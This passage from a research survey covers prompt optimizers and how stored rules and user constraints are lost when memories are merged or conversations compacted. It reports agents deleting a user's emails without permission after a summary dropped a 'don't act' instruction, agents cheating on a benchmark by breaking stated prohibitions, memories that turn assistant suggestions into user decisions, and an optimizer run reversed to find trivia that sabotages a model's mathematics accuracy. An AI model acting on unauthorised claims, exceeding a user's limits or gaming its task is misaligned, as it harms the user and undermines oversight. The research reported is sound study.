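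The other remedy had the model first list one to three points the user had to know, based on her question and the facts of her situation, and only then see and apply the notes about her preferences. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did. It would suit the manager's question about the deposit, where the assistant could decide which deadlines and exceptions she needs before considering how briefly to state them.

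## Do prompt optimizers use the feedback they are given?

A writer model can produce a sensible rule while making almost no use of the feedback. If its training already favours short summaries, it might write "be concise" whatever the manager complains about. Researchers can't detect this from a single complaint, because the rule would look like a response to it. Prompt optimizers are easier to test because they usually work from errors on questions with known answers. Researchers can replace the real errors with false ones and see whether the resulting prompts get worse.

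Most optimizers repeat the same loop.

1. Run the current prompt on a small batch of training examples.
2. Collect the errors, usually by comparing the answers with the correct ones.
3. Have a model write a critique of what went wrong and how the prompt may have caused it.
4. Have a model rewrite the prompt in light of the critique.
5. Test the new prompt on other examples, and keep the best prompt found so far.

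The target model's parameters do not change. The feedback matters in steps 3 and 4, which the writer model performs. Step 5 can produce gains without the feedback, because even random rewrites will include a few improvements, and the optimizer keeps those.

### Textual gradients

Many prompt optimizers use terms from calculus. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change the loss, a number that measures the model's errors. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In 2023 Pryzant and colleagues proposed treating written feedback about a prompt as the prompt's gradient. A later software package, TextGrad, extended the analogy to systems that call models several times.

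Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, spell out what the analogy involves. If θ is the prompt, *ŷ* the model's answer and *L* the evaluation of that answer, the chain rule gives

∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*ŷ*/∂θ)(∂*L*/∂*ŷ*).

In the textual version, a model first explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which stands in for ∂*L*/∂*ŷ*. It then explains how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, which stands in for ∂*L*/∂θ. Finally, it rewrites the prompt, which corresponds to the update θ′ = θ − α ∂*L*/∂θ, although the text has no real counterpart to the step size α.

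For the manager's complaint, the first explanation might be "leave out the discussion", and the second might be "the prompt doesn't specify what a summary should contain". The rewritten prompt would then ask for decisions and action items.

If written feedback behaved like a gradient, wrong answers in the training data should push the prompt in the wrong direction. Long training on a few examples should cause overfitting, where performance on those examples keeps rising while performance on new ones stalls or falls. Asking a model to go straight from the errors to a new prompt should also work less well than using the three separate steps.

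### Experiments with false feedback

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, used GPT-4 to optimize prompts for four tasks, including counting objects and following directions. In one experiment, they flipped the target model's answers to all the training questions, then chose "errors" from the altered answers for GPT-4 to critique. GPT-4 might therefore have to explain why the model had failed a question it had actually answered correctly.

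With Llama-2-70B-chat as the target model, prompts based on false errors scored about as well as prompts based on real errors on three tasks. On object counting they did slightly worse, though the best scores were close.

The critiques were similar too. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the object-counting critiques by topic, and most topics appeared in both conditions. One of the most common was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This made up 20% of the critiques of Llama's real errors, 12% of the critiques of its false ones, and 22.7% of the critiques of GPT-3.5 Turbo's real errors. GPT-4 sometimes raised the point when the prompt already covered it. From the second round on, more than half of the critiques of a prompt repeated an issue from earlier critiques of the same prompt.

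Ma and colleagues suggest that the optimizer bases its guesses on prior knowledge of the task. But even when the errors in their false feedback were invented, the questions and correct answers were real, so GPT-4 could still infer what the task required.

Melcer and colleagues falsified the correct answers instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions and rewrote the prompts, using 30 training questions from each of three datasets:

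- GPQA, multiple-choice science questions for experts, where the researchers marked the next option as correct
- Web of Lies, puzzles about which characters are telling the truth, where they substituted a random answer
- Multistep Arithmetic, problems with invented operators, where they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true answer.

In a separate condition, they left out the correct answers. They also compared two ways of accepting prompts. In "naive" runs, each new prompt replaced the old one automatically. In "validated" runs, Claude wrote three versions, and the best replaced the old prompt only if it did better on 50 other questions. Each setting had 30 naive runs or 5 validated ones.

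Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any dataset. Missing answers did, but only in the naive runs on Web of Lies.

A result that isn't significant means little if the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect. Melcer and colleagues estimate that each naive comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), while each validated comparison had a 12% chance. The validated results are therefore almost uninformative on their own. The naive results are much better evidence against a large effect, but wrong answers could still do moderate harm that these tests would miss.

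The other predictions were not much more accurate. The prompts showed no sign of overfitting after 100 rounds on the same 30 questions. Training on consistently wrong answers didn't make the prompts better at producing those answers. Going straight from the errors to a new prompt worked about as well as the three-step version, except in the naive runs on Web of Lies, where the three-step version did better.

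### What the prompts contained instead

Melcer and colleagues think that most of the improvement came from formatting instructions and general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit. An optimizer can find these without a correct answer key. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Showing it examples worked better on Multistep Arithmetic and Web of Lies, so the examples helped somewhat, even if it mattered little whether their answers were right.

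One of the best prompts for Web of Lies contains a false rule that raised accuracy. A few of these puzzles don't give enough information to tell whether a character is lying, so the correct answer is "unknown". Claude gave this answer too often. In the run that produced the prompt, a second model evaluated Claude's answers without the answer key and wrongly claimed that a puzzle whose answer was "unknown" had a definite solution. The optimizer turned this claim into an instruction that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The instruction helped because "unknown" is rarely the right answer.

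When the optimizer had the real answer key, it usually wrote a softer instruction, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This was better advice, but Claude often followed it only partly and gave up early, so accuracy was lower. The example may also explain why missing answers did harm on this dataset but random ones didn't. The optimizer can learn even from random answers that the puzzles usually call for a definite reply.

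Format also accounts for much of a more recent gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that a prompt optimizer called GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt required only the final answer in a box, with exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches. The optimizer probably did learn from its feedback here, but mostly about how answers were scored.

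### GEPA and the case for written feedback

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that text carries more information than a score. A program that fails to compile gets a score of zero, but the compiler's error message may identify the faulty line. GEPA passes such messages, along with the target model's reasoning, to the model that rewrites the prompt.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that starts with only the original. In each round, it picks one prompt from the pool, runs it on three training examples, and has a model rewrite it using the results and the written feedback. If the new prompt does better on the same three examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

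GEPA doesn't always pick the prompt with the best average to rewrite next. It chooses from a Pareto front, which here means the prompts that achieve the best score on at least one validation example, minus any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
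| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

B ties for the best score on example 1, but GEPA drops it because A is at least as good on every example and better on one. GEPA keeps C despite its low average because C may contain an instruction that A lacks. It picks each prompt with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best, so it would rewrite A two thirds of the time and C one third.

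The prompts GEPA produces can be very detailed. One is for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt only named the inputs and the output, a search query. GEPA's version explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed, and shouldn't just paraphrase the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the new query should name the region. This advice closely fits the feedback, which listed the relevant documents the system still had to find.

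Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2, which also adds worked examples to the prompt | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, adjusts the model's parameters using scores alone. It ran the system 24,000 times per benchmark, while GEPA averaged fewer than 4,000 runs. GRPO still did better on one benchmark, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

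These results show that GEPA works, but not how much of its success comes from the feedback. TextGrad received much the same feedback and gained only half as much. Agrawal and colleagues also varied how GEPA chose which prompt to rewrite. On four benchmarks, always choosing the prompt with the best average score gained 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for the Pareto method, so about half of the gain depended on this choice. These tests didn't change the feedback, so they can't show what would happen if it were false or missing.

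### Searching without critiques

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compares GEPA with a much simpler search. The simpler search repeatedly shows a model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt and tests that prompt, then keeps the best one. It uses no written critiques, and the model gets no information about what earlier prompts got wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

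| Benchmark | Original prompt | GEPA | Search without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about output) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
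| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The two methods tied on average, but not on every task. On HotpotQA, GEPA still led when the simple search had six times as many runs, though its lead narrowed from 6 points to 1.3. Chen suggests that written feedback may help locate errors in tasks with several steps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rest of GEPA's search. The scores come from single runs. Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a weak first attempt. With the score from that first attempt, its average would have been 59.6.

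The results for PUPA suggest that an optimizer can follow its feedback too closely. GEPA's prompt was about four times as long as the one from the simple search, and it contained exceptions taken from particular training examples that didn't carry over to the test. Similarly, the rule in ConstitutionMaker reduced a general habit of asking questions to a question about budgets. GEPA's standard instructions encourage such detail by telling the rewriting model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples and the feedback.

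In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. They kept a search similar to GEPA's and changed what the rewriting model saw. Qwen3.5-9B both wrote the prompts and answered the questions. In the version without examples, the rewriting model saw only the current prompt and a task description. The search still tested each new prompt on three examples before accepting it, as in the other versions below.

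| Dataset | Original prompt | Rewriting model saw only failures | Rewriting model saw random examples | Rewriting model saw no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 67.7 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.7 | 70.2 | 62.9 | 68.2 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 36.5 |
| Average | 45.9 | 53.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

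Giving the optimizer random examples was no better on average than giving it none. Giving it only failures was better on average, but the whole advantage came from LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, the version without examples averaged 51.4 and the version with failures averaged 50.4. Each combination had only one search, so differences of a few points could be chance.

However, the jump from 34.0% to 67.7% is too large to dismiss. Zhou and Cheng think the failures may have led to better instructions for reasoning. Another possibility is that the failures exposed a problem with length, because answers that reached the length limit counted as wrong.

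Smaller changes to the feedback have had smaller effects. In *AdaGEPA* (2026), replacing one of GEPA's examples at random made little difference, while choosing the replacement to suit the task scored about one point higher than choosing at random. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes an optimizer that receives a report on which answers its last edit fixed or broke. In an exploratory test on a legal task, the optimizer gained about as much without the report.

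Ma and colleagues had also found signs that critiques help. They took prompts that GPT-4 had revised once or twice in response to errors, then had it paraphrase them repeatedly, keeping the best versions. On most tasks these beat the best paraphrases of the original prompts, which suggests that the critiques had added useful content. The paraphrased revisions also usually beat the best prompts from the full series of critiques and revisions. The optimizer's revisions often contained a good idea, but in wording that the target model didn't use well.

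Other evidence comes from tracing individual edits. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, built an optimizer that groups all the errors into recurring types before it revises the prompt. With GPT-5 as the optimizer, they calculated

*P*(type of edit | type of failure),

the share of revisions containing a certain kind of edit among those that followed a certain kind of failure. If the optimizer ignored the failures, this share would be about the same for all of them.

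The result depended on the task. On HotpotQA, instructions about relations and search queries more often followed failures to connect facts from several documents, but instructions about the exact form of the answer followed many kinds of failure. On a set of domain-specific calculations, much the same safeguards followed quite different failures. These associations can't prove that a failure caused the edit that followed it, but they fit the mixed results of the other experiments. Optimizers respond to some specific failures and also add advice they would probably have given anyway.

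### Which edits help

General advice can do harm when it doesn't suit the task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from runs of MIPROv2, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded what the edit changed and how much accuracy rose or fell.

Optimizers may add certain instructions mostly to prompts that already perform poorly, so simply comparing average gains with and without those instructions would be misleading. Gong and Wen therefore weighted the edits. Suppose an optimizer adds reminders in 20% of all its edits, but in 40% of its edits to long prompts. An edit that adds a reminder to a long prompt then gets a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so that long prompts don't dominate the average for reminders. The estimate for each kind of edit is the weighted average gain with it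 minus the weighted average gain without it.

Four associations survived a correction for the large number of comparisons.

| Edit | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
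| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic problems | −8.3 points |

The last row is relevant to the manager's complaint, which could easily become a request for brevity. Gong and Wen suggest that such a request may suppress the step-by-step reasoning that logic problems need. The final answer can be brief even when the reasoning is long, but a target model may shorten both unless the rule clearly applies only to the answer.

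The study was observational, and optimizers often change several things in one edit, so any of these effects could be due to another change in the same edit. The figure for reminders comes mainly from one dataset, where the loss was 27.7 points before weighting, compared with 1.9 points on the other. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems started at about 97%, which left little room for any edit to help. The first row is also doubtful, because when Gong and Wen used word count as a rough check on redundant information, longer prompts were associated with gains on sequential tasks instead of losses.

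Still, the pattern is a plausible reason why gains often fail to transfer. An optimizer that finds a useful instruction for one benchmark has no evidence about whether that instruction suits another. This is the scope problem again, since the prompt includes the advice but not the kind of question it was meant for. Repeated rewriting can make this worse by pushing prompts towards short, generic text.

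Prompt optimizers may also have less left to gain on frontier reasoning models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant improvement in these models' accuracy from structured prompt search. If a model already reasons carefully and formats its answers correctly, general advice adds little. To help, an optimizer would then have to supply something the model doesn't know, such as what a particular person wants.

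### From benchmark scores to a person's wishes

A higher benchmark score shows only that a prompt produces more of what the scoring rewards. The instruction never to accept "unknown" raised the score, but it would make the prompt worse for anyone who wanted to know when a puzzle had no solution. Agrawal and colleagues showed this deliberately by reversing GEPA's objective, so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt contained a few pieces of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and it cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

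The score may not even hold up on new examples of the same task. Chen's simple search found a prompt for IFBench that scored 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test. Part of the drop occurs because the benchmark deliberately tests new kinds of instruction. Chen also points out that when many prompts are compared on a small set of examples, the best one often wins partly by luck.

In the manager's case, a developer might score prompts by having a judge model rate whether each summary is concise and complete. An optimizer could raise that score by adding headings and removing filler, even if the summaries still retold the whole discussion. The score would need to measure whether the summaries gave the manager what she wanted, so the developer would still face the original problem of finding out what that was.

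It is harder to judge how far the experiments with false feedback apply to human critiques, because the writer model can often work out what a benchmark task requires from what it already knows. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) describes two tasks where the model's expectations already matched the specification, so it could do well without learning much from feedback. But a model could not infer from general knowledge that this manager wants decisions and action items, so ignoring her feedback would harm its results far more than ignoring the answer key to a counting task.

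Models can use feedback that contradicts their defaults, at least when it is consistent and there is enough of it. Findeis and colleagues found this with choices that went against a model's default preferences. A critique can also be easier to use than a correct answer. "Leave out the discussion" identifies the problem directly, whereas a model given the correct answer has to infer why its own was wrong. "This is too long" is between the two, because it identifies a problem but leaves the model to infer what to cut.

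Ordinary users also can't rely on the search to compensate for a poor critique. GEPA can discard a bad rewrite because it tests rewrites on scored examples. The manager provides one comment, and her assistant may store the first rule the writer model produces. Agrawal and colleagues suggest giving GEPA written explanations from human graders, but their benchmark tests used automatic feedback.

A false-feedback experiment on personal rules could swap critiques between users, much as Shashidhar and colleagues tried each Enron employee's rule-writing model on the others' emails. Researchers could give the writer model the same meeting summary with either the manager's complaint or one from a colleague who wants the full discussion in less formal wording. If both complaints led to "be clear and concise", the writer model would be ignoring what the two people asked for.

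## What is lost when stored rules are merged and shortened?

Suppose the writer model correctly turned the manager's complaint into a rule to list decisions and action items and leave out the discussion. Later rewriting could still change or remove that rule, and she probably never sees the rewriting.

### Why systems rewrite their rules

One reason to merge and shorten stored rules is limited space. The context window has a fixed size, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) identifies computation, which grows with the square of the context's length, as a separate limit.

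When a long session nears the model's context limit, the software usually replaces the conversation with a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction. It affects the instructions a user gave earlier in the same session, while consolidation affects what an agent keeps for later sessions.

Duplicates are another reason to merge rules. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently next time. In one test, 147 tasks produced 290 lessons, many of them near-copies because several tasks ran into the same problem. An agent that retrieves only the few most relevant lessons may get the same advice several times and miss something else it needs. Merging the near-copies reduced the 290 lessons to 191.

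Rules can also conflict. According to Jayaram and colleagues, Anthropic's memory feature for agents, called "dreaming", resolves contradictions by keeping the most recent value. This works well for a change of address, but it would have discarded the first request of the ConstitutionMaker user who wanted at least ten hotels while browsing and exactly one when deciding.

### When a rewrite erases the details

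Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe two ways that rewriting removes useful content. The first is brevity bias, the tendency of repeated optimization to produce short, generic prompts. They cite earlier work on generating software tests, in which the optimizer kept producing nearly the same instruction, which was to create unit tests that ensure methods behave as expected. The second is context collapse, a more sudden loss that can happen when a model has to rewrite everything it has accumulated at each step and one rewrite is drastically shorter than the last.

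The example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps a growing document of strategies and code snippets.

| Point in the run | Length of the document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

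A single rewrite cut the document to 1/150 of its length, and the agent then performed worse than it would have without one. This one case doesn't show how often this happens.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a less extreme collapse. An agent doing household tasks had 50 separate notes, and the next update replaced them all with one ten-step procedure. The procedure reduced the differences between heating and cooling an object to numbered sub-steps, with no record of when each applied or what had gone wrong before. The instructions for examining an object under a lamp became one clause in a routine for moving things around. The agent still did better with the merged memory than with none, but most of the benefit was gone. *AnalogAgent* (2026) describes a more gradual loss in circuit design, where repeated rewriting removed the details that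 an agent needed to find the cause of a failure.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ACE, avoids rewriting the whole document by storing the context as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or done harm. One model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then adds them to the list, so no model can condense the rest. A further step compares the items' embeddings and removes duplicates.

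The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld figures average four completion rates, and the finance figures average accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE differs from GEPA in several ways, so the totals don't show how much the itemized list contributes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the model that extracts lessons and the repeated passes over the training tasks, the AppWorld average was still 55.1. Most of the gain therefore came from the rest of the design, which includes the list. Dynamic Cheatsheet also helped overall, despite the collapse. It averaged 51.9 when it learned during the test, and ACE averaged 56.1 under the same conditions.

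Preserving the details in a list also preserves any mistakes in it. Accuracy on a financial labelling test fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without access to the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals entering the context.

Jayaram and colleagues found further evidence against shortening. They first asked a model for a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve, which read well. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 2.9 percentage points more AppWorld tasks with these twelve rules than without memory, and 9.5 points more with all 191 merged lessons. Most of the merged lessons, 144 in all, each came from only one original lesson. A model asked for the most important rules tends to drop these because the problem each one addresses occurred only once. The manager may have a rule like this, such as a request to keep the full discussion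 when the board meets.

But a weaker model, the open model gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer lessons. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its own lessons, and 55.4% (averaged over two runs) with about 29 selected for each task. The last two results differ by only seven tasks out of 168. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, so the advantage is real by their standard but not large. They now store every lesson and decide at the time of use how many to show the model.

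These experiments measure completed tasks. An irrelevant lesson about an app is usually harmless, but an irrelevant rule about a user's taste can spoil an answer. For personal rules, the experiments therefore support keeping everything in storage more than they support putting everything in the prompt.

### Instructions that vanish during a session

Some instructions restrict how an agent may do a task without changing the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. If a user asks an agent to email Sarah that he'll be late, and to show him every draft before sending it, the email is the task and showing him the drafts is the side constraint. The constraint applies to later emails too, until he withdraws it or its scope ends.

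Wang and colleagues first reproduced a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox of 460 messages and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The inbox was too long for the context they allowed, so the conversation was compacted into a summary partway through. They then continued from 20 different summaries, using five versions of a neutral message such as "Keep going."

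The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the constraint, compared with 8% where the summary still included it. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

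To measure the loss more broadly, they inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and online research, then checked whether the shortened versions still included them. The table gives the share of constraints that survived when the user stated the constraint once, at the start.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
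| gpt-oss-120b, general summary | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general summary | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, summary with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini's histories were about twice as long, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Its results still show that a good method can be unreliable, since the same prompt preserved nearly everything in research sessions and almost nothing in chats. The chat histories combined many separate conversations, which may have made an early instruction look irrelevant.

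The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with records of coding agents working on those issues. On this set they tested only smaller open models and simple truncation, not GPT-5.4 mini, and every method kept at most 28.6% of the constraints. The practical damage was smaller than one might expect from that figure. In a test with two possible actions, a model working from the shortened history chose the permitted one in 80–86% of cases, compared with 93–98% when the researchers put the constraint back. Many of these constraints probably required something the model would have done anyway.

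### Which constraints survive

A constraint's position strongly affects whether it survives summarization. With gpt-oss-120b and the more detailed summary prompt, 36% of constraints at the start of the tool-use histories survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Rules that a user states before hours of work are therefore the most likely to be lost.

Repeating an instruction made it more likely to survive summarization, although most of the gain came within the first ten mentions. Introducing it as an important constraint or adding "For the rest of this session" also helped. With the general summary prompt, emphasis raised survival in the tool-use histories from 9.1% to 22.0%. Constraints on process, such as always searching the web before answering, survived least often. Preferences between equally valid options, such as metric over imperial units, tended to survive more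 often.

Asking the summarising model to preserve every lasting constraint raised their survival rate in chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model. A separate extractor worked much better. After every user message, a small model checks for lasting instructions and adds them to a list. The software attaches this list to the end of each summary, so the summarising model can't shorten it.

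The extractor kept 90–95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history. Models then chose the permitted action in 93–96% of cases, up from about 54% with the summary alone. With the full history, they chose it in only 59–71% of cases, so part of the benefit must come from placing the constraints right before the next request, where the model is more likely to follow them.

The researchers had planted these constraints and stated them explicitly. The extractor's instructions are to ignore one-off corrections and requests about the format of the current task, and to discard anything doubtful, so it would probably ignore the manager's only comment, "This is too long". An extractor can protect a rule that a user has already put into words, but a separate step is still needed to work out what the manager meant.

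### Why benchmarks miss the loss

An agent can lose its constraints and still do well on a test. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran more capable models on long programming and research tasks and varied how soon compaction began. Earlier compaction had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program and was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the existing version. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped cannot be recovered.

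Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models compacted more often than others, which may explain part of the difference. Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain when the cheating started.

Salle and colleagues think the scores hold up because the agent's work is on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but no file records what it was told not to do. The researchers found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, where they identified 269 constraints and checked whether each one appeared in the next summary.

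| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 19% |

Overall, 81% survived, compared with 28.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the 269 were descriptions of the product, which Wang and colleagues would treat as part of the task. Instructions about how to work are closer to side constraints, and about 64% of those survived. The sessions also came from Claude Code and used different models from Wang and colleagues' tests.

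The manager's rule contains both kinds of instruction. "List decisions and action items" describes the product, while "leave out the discussion" is a prohibition. A shortened version of the rule could easily keep the description and lose the prohibition, and her meeting notes would then include the discussion again.

### When a suggestion becomes the user's decision

A stored rule can preserve the exact content of an assistant's suggestion but lose the fact that the user never asked for it. Suppose an assistant ends a summary for a manager by offering to keep future ones to one page. The manager doesn't respond, but at the end of the session a model stores "The user wants one-page summaries."

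Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term "authority collapse" for cases where a memory seems to give an agent more permission than its source did. This can happen even when the claim in the memory is true and nobody meant to deceive.

The AuthMem-Bench test uses pairs of conversations that differ only in where a claim comes from. In one pair, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user mentions that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the policy lookup returns the same claim as a third party's report, and the user never confirms it. A model then turns each conversation into memories. If it stores "The user's home city is Asterhaven" for both, a later agent can't tell whether the claim came from the user.

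The researchers built 350 such pairs from 50 customer-service conversations. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model dropped the source of at least some claims and recorded them as the user's facts, decisions or rules. The average rate was 17.8%.

This rate makes the systems look safer than they are, because they didn't store most of the claims at all.

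| What happened to a claim the user hadn't made or approved | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not stored | 74.0% |
| Stored with its source | 8.2% |
| Stored as if it had the user's authority | 17.8% |

When a model did store such a claim, it dropped the source about two thirds of the time. The one combination with no errors had stored none of the 350 claims. Leaving out a suggestion that the user ignored may well be right, but it doesn't show that the model would have labelled the suggestion properly. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the model to store it, the error rate under their simplest instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. For GPT-5.5, which had looked among the safest, it rose from 6.9% to 44.9%.

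The risk also depended on the kind of claim.

| Source | What it became | Stored | Stored without its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report | A fact about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% |
| A procedure from outside the conversation | A standing rule | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| Partly the user, partly a tool | An unqualified fact or rule | 19.3% | 16.0% |
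| An outside suggestion | The user's preference | 15.8% | 3.3% |

Both percentages are shares of all cases of that kind. Procedures are the most worrying for stored rules, since six out of seven that reached memory had turned into standing instructions. Assistants' suggestions were distorted somewhat less often, but nearly half of those stored were recorded as the user's own decisions.

### Keeping the source with the rule

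Instructing models to preserve the source cut the error rate among the marked claims from 55.8% to 9.9% without making them store much less. The error rate still varied by model, from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

Even when a memory records its source, the agent that reads it may still use a claim the user has not authorised. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models one memory each and a request that depended on it, such as filling in a form that needed the user's home city. They compared how often the models used the claim in the memory when the user had authorised it and when the user had not.

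| Form of the memory | Used without authorisation | Used with authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim alone, with a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words, and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Naming a claim's source in a sentence made only a modest difference. The models became far more selective, with no reduction in legitimate use, when a label marked whether the claim came from the user, the assistant or a tool and the prompt explained what each label allowed.

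The labels in that test were correct by design. In a full run, one model wrote the memories, another identified the message that best supported each one, and ordinary code assigned a label based on who had sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. Labels couldn't increase successful authorised actions much, because many of the user's real statements had never been saved to memory.

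A rule that a writer model infers from feedback is harder to label. The manager typed "This is too long", and the model added the part about decisions and action items. Labeling the rule "user" hides the model's guess, but if the label is "assistant", the agent may have to ask her before following a rule she'd be happy with. A more useful record would store her words and the model's interpretation separately, and some systems do attach a quotation from the user to each rule.

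The next merge also has to preserve any such record. At IBM, an early version of the merging step rebuilt each lesson's accompanying data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the number of original lessons behind each merged one and a tag that another team relied on. Jayaram and colleagues now check that the counts after merging add up to the number of lessons before it, and if the model leaves out a lesson, they carry it over unchanged.

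### Repetition mistaken for correctness

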